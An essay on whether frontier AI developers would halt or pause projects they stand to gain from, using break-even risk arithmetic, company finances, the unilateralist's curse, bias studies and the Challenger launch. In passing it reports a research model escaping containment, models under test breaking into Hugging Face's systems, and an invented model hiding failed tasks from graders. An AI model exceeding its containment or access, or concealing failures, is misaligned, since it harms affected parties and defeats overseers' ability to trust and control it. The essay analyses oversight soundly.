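# Whether AI developers would stop a project they expect to benefit from

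## What it takes to stop an AI project

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software running on machines that somebody owns and pays to power, so many people are reassured that its makers can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. President Trump made a similar claim, saying that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This reassurance matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For these companies, a stop is any decision to end or suspend a system's training, its use inside the company or its release to the public. A pause is a stop that the company intends to lift.

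Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the idea of switching off intelligent machines as early as May 1951, in a BBC radio talk. He supposed that if machines came to think better than people, people might still keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He made this concession in passing, while arguing that humanity would feel humbled anyway. In another lecture from about the same time, he expected machines to take control at some stage.

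Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the common belief that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines work faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of its examples is a bottle factory running on a program for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

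The factory owner in Wiener's example lacks information. If he saw the sales figures, he would stop the line at once, because every further bottle loses him money. But if the bottles sold well and the factory were poisoning a river that other people drink from, he could have all the figures, be able to stop the line, and still carry on or commission another study of the river. The people who can order or prevent a stop at an AI company are in something like this position. They often have money, reputation and sincere hopes staked on the project, while much of the danger falls on others (though a large enough disaster would reach them too).

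### How a frontier project runs

Work on a new model begins with pretraining. Engineers feed an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining is technically the easiest thing to stop because the engineers save copies of the weights at intervals. They can halt a run for a faulty chip or a bad batch of data and restart it from the last copy, and they can halt it for safety in the same way. The company would keep the saved copies, the data, the methods and every earlier model, and it could use the idle chips for other work.

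In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, often with access to tools, and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Because the model now takes actions, it can do damage before the public has heard of it. Developers can also stop only part of the work at this stage. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

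How fast such a stop happens depends on people as well as software. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September 2026, a research model found a gap in the filters that kept it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds, counted from the decision to intervene.

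Before release, or instead of it, comes internal use: the company's own staff run the model, for instance to write code and to help build the next model. Stopping this is a matter of withdrawing access from employees and from the automated agents that work for them. The company controls those accounts and can act quickly, but it gives up a tool that its own research may lean on, and whatever code the model has already written stays in place. Outsiders have little view of this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases. (OpenAI draws the boundaries between stages a little differently, dividing the work in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* into research, internal deployment and external deployment.)

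A company can very quickly withdraw a model it has released, whether customers chat with it or connect their own software to it. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It restored access in stages and had Fable 5 back in service worldwide on July 1. The withdrawal cut off access but left the models themselves intact. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot cut off access this way, because it has no control over other people's copies.

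An on-call engineer may stop a run, but the decision to shelve a model for six months belongs to the company's top leaders. OpenAI sets out its process in the *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the 2025 version, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting the document since August 2026.

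### Why there is no single plug

Turing could imagine someone cutting the power because a computer in 1951 stood in one room. A modern model is a file of weights, and its developer runs copies in many data centres, often including some owned by cloud companies. Axios noted that a company could turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many of them.

Customers make a project even harder to stop. A business that builds an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, connects the developer's model to its own program, which holds the passwords and sends the emails. The program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent, but halting it at any one of them leaves something running.

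| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What can go on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The business running the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
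| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with requests to its tools under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use: export controls govern who acquires them, not how they run |
| The electricity | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the building; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

None of these halts can recall a message or payment that the agent has already sent. This obstacle is serious, but it is far smaller before release, while the model is still in training and contained, because one company holds the weights, runs the program and controls the servers. The developer's technical power to stop is most complete at this stage, but the company has also spent heavily on the model and earned nothing from it.

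### Means, authority and willingness

A company that tells its directors or a regulator it can stop a project could be claiming any of three things. It may mean that it has the technical means, a tested command that halts the work. It may mean that a particular person has the authority to give the command and that others will carry it out over objections. Or it may mean that this person would be willing to give the command when the evidence called for it and the company would lose a lot by stopping. An outsider can check the means by watching a drill, and can check authority by reading the company's policies and asking who has overruled whom. Willingness is much harder to check, because the company loses almost nothing in a drill, so a drill doesn't show what people would do when stopping meant a large loss.

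An invented company is nine weeks into reinforcement learning on a new model. Engineers tested the halt command last month and it worked. Under company policy, the chief executive and the head of safety can each suspend any run, and either can act alone. Both the command and the policy would pass an inspection. The head of safety then learns that the model concealed a failed task from its graders in four of three hundred test sessions. A rival has announced a launch for the following month, and investors are waiting to see this model before they put in more money. She orders a larger test instead of halting the run, which seems careful, and training continues in the meantime. The testers find the behaviour again at about the same rate. The chief executive asks whether older models did it too, and some did. Nobody ever refuses to stop the run, but it finishes before the question returns to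 the agenda.

The same gap has been measured in aviation. Pilots who come in to land too fast or too high, which the industry calls an unstable approach, are required to break off the landing and go around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, although they have the controls and the authority to go around. The figure does not carry over to AI companies, whose executives have days or weeks to think where a pilot has seconds. But it does show that people can fail to stop without being greedy, and even when their own lives are at stake.

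Some engineering proposals also depend on developers being willing to stop. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has suggested building an AI whose main goal is to be off. It does useful work as a second choice until it is strong enough to defeat its containment, and then it shuts itself down. Perez points out that the scheme's guarantee depends on the developers then ceasing to make stronger systems.

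When a company doesn't stop a project, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is unwilling to stop or sees no need to. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as taking measures such as slower releases and, at OpenAI, a pause in some work, and added, "But neither is stopping." Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If so, it had no reason to pause. This is why the evidence about whether a pause is needed, and who judges that evidence, matters so much.

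### Four questions about any stop, and a fifth

Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice, and that talk of a red button hides most of it. He asks four questions of any arrangement for stopping a dangerous technology:

- What can anyone interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm as a side effect?
- Who may order the interruption, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
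- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

Anthropic was able to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so, but there was no agreement on whether the evidence justified the withdrawal or who should decide. The government acted on a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez saw the dispute as mainly about who should have the final say on the model's safety.

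A fifth question is what the person deciding stands to gain or lose. Perez touches on it when he observes that the party profiting from a system may lack an incentive to interrupt it. It deserves separate treatment because the answer affects the other four. Someone who gains from continuing will tend to want stronger evidence before stopping, and will find it easier to trust colleagues who hope for the same gain than outsiders who do not. With agents, as Perez notes, the regulated firm largely judges whether the evidence is sufficient, so the expected gain affects how the company interprets test results even before it decides whether to stop.

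### Stops that are wrong

Stopping more often isn't always better, though. Perez examines a simple case, the red stop button beside an escalator, and finds that it can fail both by stopping the escalator when it should keep running and by not stopping it when it should.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A couple of them briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. The riders had nothing to gain by leaving the escalator running. A transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about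 two minutes.

People can also make the opposite mistake and press an escalator's emergency stop button without cause. A sudden halt can injure people standing on the steps, which is why London's railway byelaws set a fine for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its stop buttons because it was worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

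Stopping an AI project can also be a mistake. An unjustified withdrawal takes a model away from people who rely on it, and a clumsy one can leave an agent's work half done. It is hard to judge whether the June order was such a mistake, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The fifth question also applies to officials. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but would lose nothing from a needless halt has a reason to stop a project too early.

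## Working out what the decision-makers lose by stopping

Nine weeks into its training run, the invented company's chief executive might continue even if they knew exactly how likely the new model was to cause a disaster. How much risk a person will accept depends on what they stand to gain and lose, and the chief executive's gains and losses differ from the public's. A short calculation shows how large that difference can be.

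### The break-even risk

Count stopping as zero and measure everything against it. If the project goes well, continuing brings a party some gain, G. With probability p it goes badly and brings a loss, L. The expected result of continuing is (1 − p)G − pL, which is better than zero as long as

p < G / (G + L).

The fraction on the right is that party's break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which continuing and stopping are equally good for it. Only the ratio of G to L matters. Someone with a thousandth of the company's gains and a thousandth of its losses has the same break-even risk as the company. The figures here are invented:

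| Party | G | L | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 20% |
| Everyone affected, including the developer | 30 | 2,970 | 30/3,000 = 1% |

If the true risk is between 1 and 20 percent, the developer continues against the general interest even though its chief executive has estimated the risk correctly. Better testing therefore wouldn't resolve the conflict. At 10 percent, for example, the developer expects a net gain of 5, while everyone together expects a net loss of 270. These results differ because the developer collects a third of the gain but bears little more than 1 percent of the loss.

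People inside these companies sometimes give high estimates. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent. That estimate covers AI in general rather than a single project, so it can't go straight into the formula. But it shows that people can think the danger is large and still keep working for a developer.

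The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Cutting p by one percentage point is worth 0.5 to the developer and 30 to everyone, so a developer that buys only the safeguards worth more to it than they cost will reject many that are worth their cost to everyone. Safeguards can be expensive. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI has chosen not to bill customers for it.

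### Why the developer's loss is small

The owners of a company have limited liability. If it fails, they can lose what they invested, but its creditors and victims can't normally take their other assets. Suppose the 40 in the example is everything the developer is worth. The victims of a disaster would then collect at most 40, however much a court awarded them. The shareholders would lose the same 40 whether the disaster cost the world 50 or 2,970.

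In practice the victims might collect much less. A company's market value mostly reflects its expected future profits, and the kind of disaster that led the victims to sue would reduce or eliminate those profits.

Many of the victims would also have had no dealings with the company. A customer who thinks a model is dangerous can refuse to buy it or ask for a lower price. A hospital that loses its records to somebody else's runaway agent never had that chance, and it has to work out whose model did the damage before it can sue.

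Stronger liability law could raise L, but a developer made to pay for all the harm would abandon some projects that are good for people on the whole. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2,970, its break-even risk would be about 0.3 percent. A loss of 990 would bring that to 1 percent, the same as everyone's, but a company worth 40 could not pay either amount.

Compulsory insurance could cover the difference. If the risk were 10 percent, an insurer that took on the other 950 would need a premium of at least 95, and no company would pay that for a chance to gain 10. At 1 percent the premium would be 9.5, exactly what the developer could expect to make from continuing. The developer would therefore stop at the point where everyone else wanted it to, and it would pay for the risk in this year's budget instead of after a disaster. The insurer would also have a financial reason to check the safety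 evidence.

This depends on the insurer having a fair estimate of p, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to estimate it from. Insurers also have limited reserves. Neither liability nor insurance works for a disaster that nobody survives, because no one would be left to sue or make a claim. An insurer could therefore charge almost nothing for cover against human extinction without ever losing money. A legislature could partly solve this by letting courts penalise near misses according to the harm they might have caused, since people would still be alive to sue.

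The rules on what companies must tell investors have a similar gap, because they assume that the worst outcome is financial. The State of AI, an industry news site, pointed this out before Anthropic filed its listing papers and predicted that the company would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The filing went a little further, referring to "existential risks to society" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, reports that it mentions this danger only briefly.

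### What makes the developer's loss larger

A developer survives smaller accidents and has to pay for them. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects such accidents to hurt investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. OpenAI's August pause is some evidence that these costs matter to developers. OpenAI paused partly because of a July breach in which models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other reason was an unreleased model's strong result on tests of hacking ability.

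Reputation matters most to a developer with a few large buyers. Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, by Nolan's account, and nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an accident drove away even one of these companies, Anthropic would notice at once. But buyers can punish a developer only for accidents that they hear about and can trace to it.

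Staff can add to the pressure. Anthropic warned investors that employees who came to doubt its commitment to its values might leave. OpenAI has already lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Such departures hurt a company because these people are hard to replace. But the most worried employees tend to leave first, and those who stay are less likely to object next time.

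A large enough disaster would also kill the chief executive along with everyone else. For disasters on that scale, fear of death brings the developer's break-even risk closer to the public's, though probably not all the way. An executive who expects a fortune and a place in history has more to gain from taking the risk than a stranger does, and some people choose to risk death, such as those who climb mountains that kill a noticeable share of climbers. Fear of death gives the executive no reason to stop when the likely victims live somewhere else, and less reason if the executive thinks a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

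### What a stop costs

So far, stopping has cost nothing. Usually it does cost something, and that cost, K, makes continuing look better by comparison. A party that loses K by stopping will continue as long as (1 − p)G − pL is better than −K, which makes its break-even risk

(G + K) / (G + L).

If stopping costs the developer 10 (K = 10), its break-even risk doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If everyone affected bore the same cost of 10, their break-even risk would rise only from 1 to about 1.3 percent. If stopping would ruin the company, K is 40, the same as L, and the developer's break-even risk is 100 percent. The owners would lose everything whether they stopped or the project failed, so even a small chance of success is worth taking for them.

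Some of K is lost revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Withdrawing every model would put all of that at risk. Halting a training run loses no sales that week, but it delays the next product and leaves expensive chips underused. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, and a company generally owes rent on machines whether or not it uses them.

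A long stop may also drive away researchers who joined to build the most capable models. It can delay a sale of shares or lower the price, so a halt in the months before a listing costs more than the same halt a few years earlier.

A developer loses less by pausing than by stopping, because it keeps most of the gain. If six months of extra work would remove the danger and still leave the developer 8 of its 10, it does better to pause whenever the risk is above 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for stopping altogether. This helps explain why a company might accept a short pause but resist an open-ended one. If rivals would take its customers during those six months, the developer would keep much less of the 10.

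### Why stopping gets harder as a project succeeds

Stopping a project early in training disappoints the developer and its investors. A year after release, withdrawing the model may also disrupt an accounting firm that has rebuilt its work around it, a clinic that uses it to sort referrals, and people who talk to it every evening and have grown attached to it. They would all have reason to object, and many of their objections would be good. The harm from withdrawal would be certain and immediate, while the evidence of danger might still be in dispute.

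Developers encourage businesses to rely on their models because customers pay for a service they can depend on. Engineers add backup servers and spare capacity so that a fault in one place won't interrupt the service, which makes it safer for a business to depend on the model. This can also make the model harder to switch off, even if nobody intends that.

If K in the example grows from 2 to 10 to 30 while G and L stay the same, the developer's break-even risk rises from 24 to 40 to 80 percent. The developer might then continue in the third year despite evidence that would have led it to stop in the first. In reality G and L would change too, but reliance on the model raises the break-even risk.

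When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers had only had three days to build on it and could go back to older models. Dina reports that the company's revenue grew by 144 percent that quarter and by about 47 percent in the next. Those figures don't isolate the effect of the withdrawal, but they suggest the company could afford it, though the same order a year later could have cost far more.

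The company's own research also comes to depend on the model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a June 2026 report from the Anthropic Institute, which found that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was producing about eight times as much per day as in 2024. Withdrawing such a model from staff would slow nearly all the company's work, including finding out what was wrong with the model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

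The Institute's report also recommended that the world keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic had confidentially filed its draft listing papers three days earlier. The listing doesn't contradict the recommendation, but it gave Anthropic more to lose from a pause.

A developer can limit K in advance by keeping an older model ready for customers to fall back on, negotiating leases that allow for delays, and warning investors to expect pauses. A director or auditor could ask for an estimate of what a three-month stop would cost today and compare it with the previous year's estimate.

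### The money at stake at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can't work out G, L and K for a real company, but published figures give an idea of the scale. The revenue and margins in the table come from Dina. OpenAI's fundraising plans come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's listing price and staff holdings come from Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's share awards comes from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

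| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating margin before the cost of share awards | −109% | 15% |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round under way in November | $1.5 trillion, at the offer price |
| Share listing | Delayed until 2027 | November 19, 2026 |
| Staff equity | Awards cost $2.6 billion in the quarter | About $232 billion held |

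(The revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.)

OpenAI depends on investors to keep going. In 2025 it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and it doesn't expect a profit before 2030. When it announced its August pause, investors were already unhappy that revenue had grown by only 18 percent in the second quarter (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI still went ahead with the pause, but a stop long enough to frighten investors off could threaten the company's survival, and in that case K approaches L.

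Anthropic is in a stronger financial position and could probably pay for a stop of several months, though it is less clear whether its shareholders would accept one. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable. Nolan reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion.

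Anthropic's employees also hold about $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, and at least 400 early recruits have $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that the total is the gross value of options and stock units, so staff would keep less after tax and the price of exercising their options. Even so, a stop that took a tenth off the offer price would cost the average employee about $4.4 million on paper. The price can easily move that much. On the first day of trading, it rose from $83 to nearly $115, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

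Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Until then, most of their wealth depends on how investors judge the company's next few months.

### When the decision-makers would give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders hold about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80 percent of it. The pledge could lower their break-even risk, the level above which stopping is the better choice for them. Suppose an invented founder stands to gain 10, all in money, or lose 40, with 10 of the loss in shares and 30 in things like reputation and personal safety. If the founder stops caring about four-fifths of the money, the gain falls to 2 and the loss to 32, and the break-even risk drops from 20 to about 6 percent.

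But people who give money away usually care what it does. The founders' gifts could total more than $100 billion, by Fore's account. A founder who expects that money to save lives has an unselfish reason to protect the share price, and for that founder the break-even risk stays at 20 percent. (The pledge doesn't affect who runs the company either, because the founders' voting control comes from a separate share with no economic value.)

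A sincere belief in the project can have the same effect on someone who owns no shares. A trustee might give everybody's interests equal weight and agree that a disaster would mean a loss of 2,970, but also think the project will cure most diseases, and so put the gain to everyone at 742.5 instead of 30. Her break-even risk would be 742.5/3,712.5, or 20 percent, the same as the developer's. It would also be 20 percent if she kept the gain at 30 but thought that stopping would cause the world a loss of 570, for example through deaths while a cure was delayed. Taking away her salary and forbidding her to own shares would not change her break-even risk in either case.

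She may also be right. If the benefits are that large, continuing at a risk of 10 percent is in the general interest, and the people who want to stop are mistaken. But someone who counts all future generations among the victims might estimate the loss as a hundred times larger, and would then want to stop at a risk as low as one in ten thousand.

Fore reports that Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. That may weaken the financial reason for continuing a project, but it is also likely to bring in people who expect a great deal from it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This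 gives directors legal room to stop a project at a loss to shareholders, but also to continue a dangerous one because they believe humanity needs it.

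## Allowing for the bias of people who believe in the project

Suppose a director gives everyone's interests equal weight, works out a break-even risk of 1 percent, and intends to stop the project if the risk is higher. The true risk is 5 percent, but her honest estimate is half a percent, so she votes to continue. Changing her pay or her values wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the estimate. She may have got the job partly because she was optimistic, or the job may have made her optimistic.

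### How the most optimistic team ends up deciding

A group can take on too many harmful projects even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several parties who can each carry out a project alone, and who each want to do so only if it would be good for everybody. Each party estimates the project's value with some error. Since one party is enough, whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overvalued the item most.

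Suppose a project's true value is −1, where zero would leave the world no better or worse off. Each team's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A team proceeds if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error larger than 1, so a single team would wrongly proceed about 16 percent of the time. With five independent teams, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 58 percent. With ten teams, each as likely to err as before, that chance rises to 82 percent.

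The team that went ahead will sincerely believe in the project. Their sincerity is little evidence that they are right, because a team without that belief would have held back. Within a company, people who think a project is harmful are also less likely to join it and more likely to leave, so those who rise to run it have been selected for optimism several times.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence and reasoning, which may be enough to settle the disagreement. If it isn't, they can leave the decision to the group, by a vote or through an existing institution, while keeping their own opinions. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's tilt towards action. On the assumptions of the example, these arrangements give very different results:

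| How five teams decide | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any team may proceed alone | 58% |
| One team, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 1% |

Teams that can't communicate can still correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Each team sets this cut-off by asking what the project is probably worth if every other team has looked at it and declined. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four. With a cut-off of 1, the chance that at least one of four teams takes on our harmful project falls from about 50 percent to about 9 percent.

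Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project because they judged it a bad idea and never built up the means. A vote among frontier developers would leave these people out.

The curse also applies when any one party can block a project. If five parties each have that power and the project's true value is +1, at least one of them will block it 58 percent of the time. A company that lets many people stop work on their own authority should expect some needless stops, which do less harm if each is a short pause.

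### When the teams share their mistakes

The 58 percent figure holds only if the teams make independent errors. AI developers' errors aren't independent, because they read the same research, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If all five teams made the same error, they would behave like one team and the figure would fall to 16 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would be about 41 percent.

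When teams share an error, the curse is milder, but a majority vote is also less effective against it. Suppose a faulty safety test leads every team to overrate the project by 1, on top of its own random error. Each team now proceeds half the time, and a majority vote also approves the project half the time. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay criticising the idea of the curse, describes a population in which 90 percent take their opinion from one guru, so the large majority reflects only one person's thinking.

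The essay raises the objection that people who act alone have often done a great deal of good, as Ignaz Semmelweis did when he promoted handwashing in hospitals against the opinion of other doctors. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record is awkward for their argument. They reply that strong pressures to conform may have held people back in the past, so that the curse happened to be useful.

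How much the curse matters also depends on whether later checks can catch a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch any dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such protection: for rare but extreme risks, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups.

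### Judging a case from one side

Experiments suggest that taking a side changes what people believe, which would add to the bias from selection. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Each person guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and the pair then tried to settle while their legal fees mounted. People who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony settled less often than those who learned afterwards. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design relies on the idea that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

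When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, settlements fell again, but by much less. They called the replication a success, although one of their statistical analyses weakly favoured no effect. The effect on whether people settle may therefore be small.

The effect on what people predict looks more solid. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students took randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court argument in class. Most spent 40 minutes or less on the case, and none stood to gain anything from the real one. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

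An AI company's safety staff are in some ways closer to auditors, who must judge a company's accounts while that company pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half imagined working for the company, and half for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. The difference was modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the auditors were answering a questionnaire and had no real client to please. They also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

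In a second experiment, members of the public and students acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, they gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation. In a third experiment with new participants, the gap was smaller, with sellers' agents at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

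Agents on a flat fee were biased too. The researchers found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay depended on the price, though with only 56 agents in six groups they could easily have missed one. Taking away an executive's shares may therefore not fix their judgement. Someone who has spent three years defending a project to investors and friends may keep seeing it as a defender would, and may not notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

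People may also stick with a failing project because they chose it. In Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Students whose chosen part did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who had inherited the same bad choice from somebody else gave it about $9 million.

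This finding has held up less well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat it with 365 people and found that participants simply put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation and found conditional support for having one person make the first decision and another make the later ones. An assessor shouldn't assume that whoever approved a training run will keep backing it, but asking somebody else to review it is an easy precaution.

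### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Freezing weather was forecast in Florida, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the joints between sections of each booster would be too stiff in the cold to keep hot gas from escaping. Soot had leaked past a seal on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

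NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. He asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching and gave up when they saw they were persuading no one. Four managers then made the decision. The most senior, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his vote. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,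 killing all seven people on board.

Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident that this time the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Lund said much the same. The engineers couldn't prove it, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. If the contractor had been required to show that launching was safe, the same gap in the data would have been a reason to wait.

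They also had better evidence than they used. Nobody at the teleconference presented a comparison by temperature of all the flights, including those without damage. The commission's *Report to the President* (1986) makes that comparison. The seals had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

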